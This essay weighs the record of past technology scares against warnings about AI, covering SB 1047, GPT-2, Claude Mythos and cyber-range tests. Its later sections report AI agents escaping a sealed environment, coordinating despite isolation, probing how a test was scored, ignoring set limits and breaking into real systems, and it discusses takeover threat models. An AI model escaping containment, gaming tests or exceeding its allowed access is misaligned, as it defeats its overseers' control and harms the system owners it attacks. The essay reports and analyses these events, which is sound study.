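| Undecided | No high confidence that the activity is safe | Long-term use of mobile phones |
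| Unregulated alarm | Governments never acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered only one of several dangers | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | Removing one danger would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Governments acted and the danger was absent | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, a fungal disease of American maize, and the swine flu of 1976. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu strain resembling that of 1918, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. Food irradiation is one technology that needed less caution, though Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that they can think of none in history.

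The figure of 4 in 88 is the share of critics' accusations of false alarm that held up, not the share of all warnings that were false. Most of the accusations came from a handful of books. The study's definition is also too strict for the question Alexander's opponents are asking, because it counts a scare as a false alarm only if a government acted on it. That excludes the vaccine scare, which was a false alarm by any ordinary standard. It also excludes the scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer, whether or not that scare was justified. Some of the undecided cases may also prove to be false alarms. In 2024, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

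Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled risks "real" without any demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or disputed statistical associations as causes. Even a risk that doesn't exist can pass as real under such criteria, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

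Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with ignored warnings that proved true. Their chapter belongs to a European Environment Agency series made up mostly of such ignored warnings, so they are comparing two sets of cases that people chose already knowing the outcomes. They do show that many of the scares on critics' lists were not clearly false, which is a good reason to check those examples before repeating them.

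The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample. He judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 in hindsight, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book in Resources. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed the cases because they were controversial. They included thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and the flavouring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

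Mazur's result suggests that using a single base rate for all scares discards useful information, and that scientists' warnings about their own field deserve more weight than kings' objections to coffee houses. This gives some support to people worried about AI, but the support is limited because Mazur's scientists were mostly warning about products already in use, whose effects others could measure. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that leading AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong.

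### Warnings that people acted on

Any count of failed alarms has another problem, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks false afterwards. Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings are true and that people avert 40 of those 50 disasters. The record will show 10 disasters and 90 quiet outcomes. A historian who counts all 90 as false alarms will report a false-alarm rate of 90%, when the true rate is 50%.

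Nitrites may be a small example. In the late 1970s American scientists worried that these preservatives formed carcinogens in the body. A ban would have risked botulism, so in 1978 the government lowered the permitted amount in bacon and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Critics later listed the episode among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

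The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Some of Alexander's commenters cited this as a warning that worked. One estimated that about half of small businesses had done nothing, so he had expected serious damage and was still puzzled that they avoided it. Another suggested that software vendors had fixed the problem for them in ordinary updates. If so, those businesses don't show what would have happened without repairs. The bug was real, but it's much less clear how much of the spending was necessary.

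When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show whether the warning was false or helped people prevent the disaster. Crediting the warning requires separate evidence, which exists for the ozone layer. Scientists measured the damage, identified the chemicals responsible and watched their concentrations fall after governments restricted them.

Warnings that people heeded also complicate Mueller's conclusion. He approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial that argues society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If earlier dangers passed because of such restraint, that outcome depended on people taking some warnings seriously, so it is no reason to ignore the next one.

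### Extinctions that nobody could record

The fact that the world has never ended is weak evidence that past risks were low. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to record it, so any historian who looks back will find a past without extinction, however high the risks were.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that no one could have observed humanity's extinction. Suppose the annual risk of extinction over the past 80 years was either 1% or 0.1%, with even odds. The chance of surviving all 80 years is about 45% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 33%. If it doesn't count, because no observer could have found anything else, the probability stays at 50%. In a well-known argument that survival does count, the philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner whom a whole firing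 squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

The problem affects few of the cases on the sceptics' lists. A famine or a third world war would very probably have left survivors to write about it, so its absence from the record is evidence. The absence of smaller disasters is also evidence, because if new technologies often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a large part of humanity and left survivors to record it.

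## Whether AI fits the pattern

Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists commit attacks. If AI will eventually be able to do these things, the only dispute is about when. Testing each larger model therefore makes sense, even though the first few tests will probably find nothing.

### California's SB 1047

His example is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. He writes that it would have required exhaustive safety tests for any AI bigger than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training roughly measures a model's scale. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text, which sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California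 Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version also gives 10^26, so Alexander was probably not working from an old draft. He may have been thinking of the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he describes the threshold as a little above the biggest existing AIs. That description fits 10^26 better, since Meta had already used almost 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model it released in July 2024.

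The bill would have made developers write a safety plan before training, including a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

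The doctor in Alexander's story tells the patient not to take the drug, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to check for danger first and allowed them to go ahead if the risk was reasonable. The bill's approach is much easier to defend, because a check can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he did not use the anti-caution argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to using model size as the test, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and the public might feel falsely secure. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

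Newsom's objection also exposes a weakness in the drug comparison. A milligram of a drug is always the same, but developers get more ability out of each operation as their methods improve, and they can add tools to a model after training. A harmless model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2023 therefore doesn't show that every model trained with that much computing power will be harmless in 2026. This makes thresholds based on computing power less reliable, but it also weakens the argument that past models have shown how much computing power is safe.

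Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back" version. It requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, and most of it took effect in January 2026.

### What the earlier warnings said

According to Alexander, some people argued that AI safety advocates had "freaked out" about models of 10^23 FLOP and then 10^24, and had been wrong both times. He doesn't name anyone who did either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten criticized Alexander for explaining away failed predictions. When another commenter asked for a link to a single prediction of AI danger that had proved false, the first admitted to having no idea where to find one.

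The closest match is a set of rules proposed in 2023 by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It recommended outside audits and strict security for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Developers would also have had to stop work on models they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download, and nothing terrible followed. That limit now looks too low, and proposals like it give critics a fair reason to think safety advocates are too quick to regulate. But recommending an audit is different from predicting a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton did predict in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, but that prediction can't be proven wrong until 2043.

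Some people have made bolder predictions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that many of those who fear AI have insisted that human-level AI is only two or three years away, and he worries that nobody will listen when it really does arrive. Anyone who gave a confident date should lose credibility if it passes uneventfully, but the forecasts Marcus was disputing in summer 2025 were for 2027 or 2028.

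The best-known supposed false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls the decision an experiment and says the company is "not sure that it is the right decision today". It doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although people often say that OpenAI declared GPT-2 to be so.

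Six months later, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It released the full model that November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never materialized, probably in part because similar models were already available. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was therefore a false alarm, though a tentative one. Later models did make fake articles and spam cheap to produce, so OpenAI was roughly right about the harm but expected it too early. Alexander says a careful person will make this kind of mistake.

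### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 another company, Anthropic, withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. In June it put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that this came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing.

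In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that the world had not ended and that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had gone on to Anthropic. The overlap in people is worth noticing, but the world's survival is weak evidence that the model was safe. Only vetted organisations had it for the two months before the June release, so there was little reason to expect a disaster even if it was dangerous. Similarly, a patient who refuses the 1,000 mg dose and lives doesn't learn whether it was deadly. The June release doesn't show that the delay was pointless either, because Fable 5 came with added safeguards and the selected organisations had had time to make repairs.

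Other sceptics looked at what the model could do. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport noted that Anthropic's previous model had already found over 500 exploitable flaws. That model scored 67% on one standard test and Mythos scored 83%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models spotted some of the flaws Mythos had found. One of his readers replied that the experimenters had shown those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs.

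Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". It distinguished finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but those organisations were also spending far more to find them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

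Newport's word "incremental" is less reassuring than it sounds, because in a rising-risk case steady progress is enough to reach the threshold. Going from 500 mg to 1,000 mg doubled the dose, just as going from 250 to 500 had. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought Mythos was roughly in line with earlier progress, given its size and the time that had passed, but that AI had still crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability was frightening.

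### Warnings as marketing

Many critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar point about system cards, the reports that companies publish on their models' tests and failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included one alarming story but left out how much people had prompted and helped the model.

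The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that alarm about AI may work as salesmanship and distract from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, though he thinks many of the people giving warnings believe them.

The marketing theory doesn't easily explain people who leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists several, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That accusation seems unlikely to help market either company. More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post, but Lichtenberg cautions that a claim can spread because others are repeating it, whether or not it is true.

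The companies also work with new models weeks before anyone else and see early training results months ahead, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. This inside knowledge is a reason to listen to them, but it also means that nobody else can check what they say. Newport would ignore almost everything the companies claim until somebody independent has verified it, which seems a good rule and is compatible with Alexander's advice to keep testing. The British government's AI Security Institute did confirm an advance with Mythos, which *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls "a step up" from its predecessors. Anthropic's motives therefore matter much less to the question of whether the model could hack.

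### Real break-ins and a harder test

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

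*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's own models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real.

Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI for the July break-in. The company had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet, and its staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball is right that reports of an AI that had "gone rogue" understated the company's responsibility. But Alexander's prediction was about what AI would be able to do, and OpenAI's security failure doesn't make the agents any less able to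 hack.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The network was still a hard target, with no planted way in.

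This is the best evidence for Alexander's argument so far. Someone who had watched GPT-5.6 Sol fail repeatedly might have concluded that the network was safe from AI, and would soon have been wrong. Progress has also been faster than the testers expected. In November 2025 the institute estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster estimate.

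The evidence on terrorism is weaker. American authorities said that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in California in May 2025 had used an AI chatbot to research explosives. That is some help, but SB 1047 would not have counted harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. It would be more worrying if AI gave someone an ability they could not otherwise have had.

### Two meanings of "dangerous AI"

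AI that can hack is dangerous, like a weapon, because people may misuse it. Many of the most alarming warnings are about a different danger, that people will lose control of AI and it will take power or wipe them out. Showing that the first danger is real doesn't show that the second is. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who called warnings about advanced AI unfalsifiable made a similar distinction, granting that warnings of "mundane" harm had largely come true.

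*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* doesn't distinguish between warnings about hacking and warnings about a takeover. It says that AI "has to be powerful" eventually, and that the chance of this grows with time. That is hard to dispute, but a powerful AI might still do what people tell it. The argument that a threshold must exist therefore works well for hacking but much less well for a takeover, which also requires AI to act against human wishes and people to be unable to stop it.

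If an AI passes a hacking test, that should only slightly change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. Suppose they put that chance at 10%. They also think there was a 95% chance that AI would be this good at hacking by now if a takeover is coming, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The test result then raises their estimate to just under 12%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever skilled hacking was likely either way.

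The models' behavior is more informative than their capabilities. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should think about Mythos in terms of loss of control as well as misuse. During Anthropic's internal testing, an early version escaped from a sealed environment and posted details of its escape on public websites. Anthropic said that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. In July, hundreds of agents ignored limits people had set for them. These are small examples of what people who fear an AI takeover predict.

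These incidents are also a long way from a takeover. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause human extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI break-in, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball has a point, since agents trying to score better on a test are not obviously on the way to seeking power. But the limited damage is no reason for comfort, because the agents were not supposed to get out, just as the shuttle's seals were not supposed to erode.

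### Whether defences can keep up

In the drug story the lethal dose never changes. With AI, the level of capability needed to cause a disaster may rise, because people repair their software and learn to cope with each new model. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that enough well-meaning people with 10^26 FLOP models could stop a malicious person with a 10^27 FLOP model, provided they had practised. Another asked whether enough tyrannosaurs could stop Godzilla, and doubted that the defenders' models would all be trustworthy or that their owners would cooperate. If the first commenter is right, the chance of disaster need not rise with each model, and one of the premises of Alexander's argument is false.

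In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a more developed version of this view. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Their argument answers Alexander better than counting past false alarms does, because they accept that the models are getting more capable and ask what else is changing.

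The record of 2026 is mixed. Defenders got a head start because they were given Mythos first, and Epoch AI reports that they found a great many flaws. But such a head start may not last long. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep such abilities from malicious users. The December test can't settle the matter, because it had no active defenders. Defences also improve partly because people heed warnings.

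### The cost of waiting

Several of Alexander's commenters objected that caution also carries risks. They argued that if America slows down, China may not, and people will go on dying of diseases that AI might have helped cure. One worried about a future in which only governments have powerful AI. Another thought it better for AI to fail early, while computers are weaker, so that the failures alert everyone. Someone replied that people should try to prevent an accident rather than wait for one and hope to recover.

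Withholding a model can carry risks of its own. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release Mythos even if the model had to refuse too many requests about hacking, because a company learns much more about a model once the public is using it. He also thought it risky for a company to keep its best models for internal use.

These drawbacks are a strong argument against a long pause but a much weaker one against testing. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, so a thorough assessment would probably have added little to the total cost of most of them. But tests can also do harm if the people running them are careless, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
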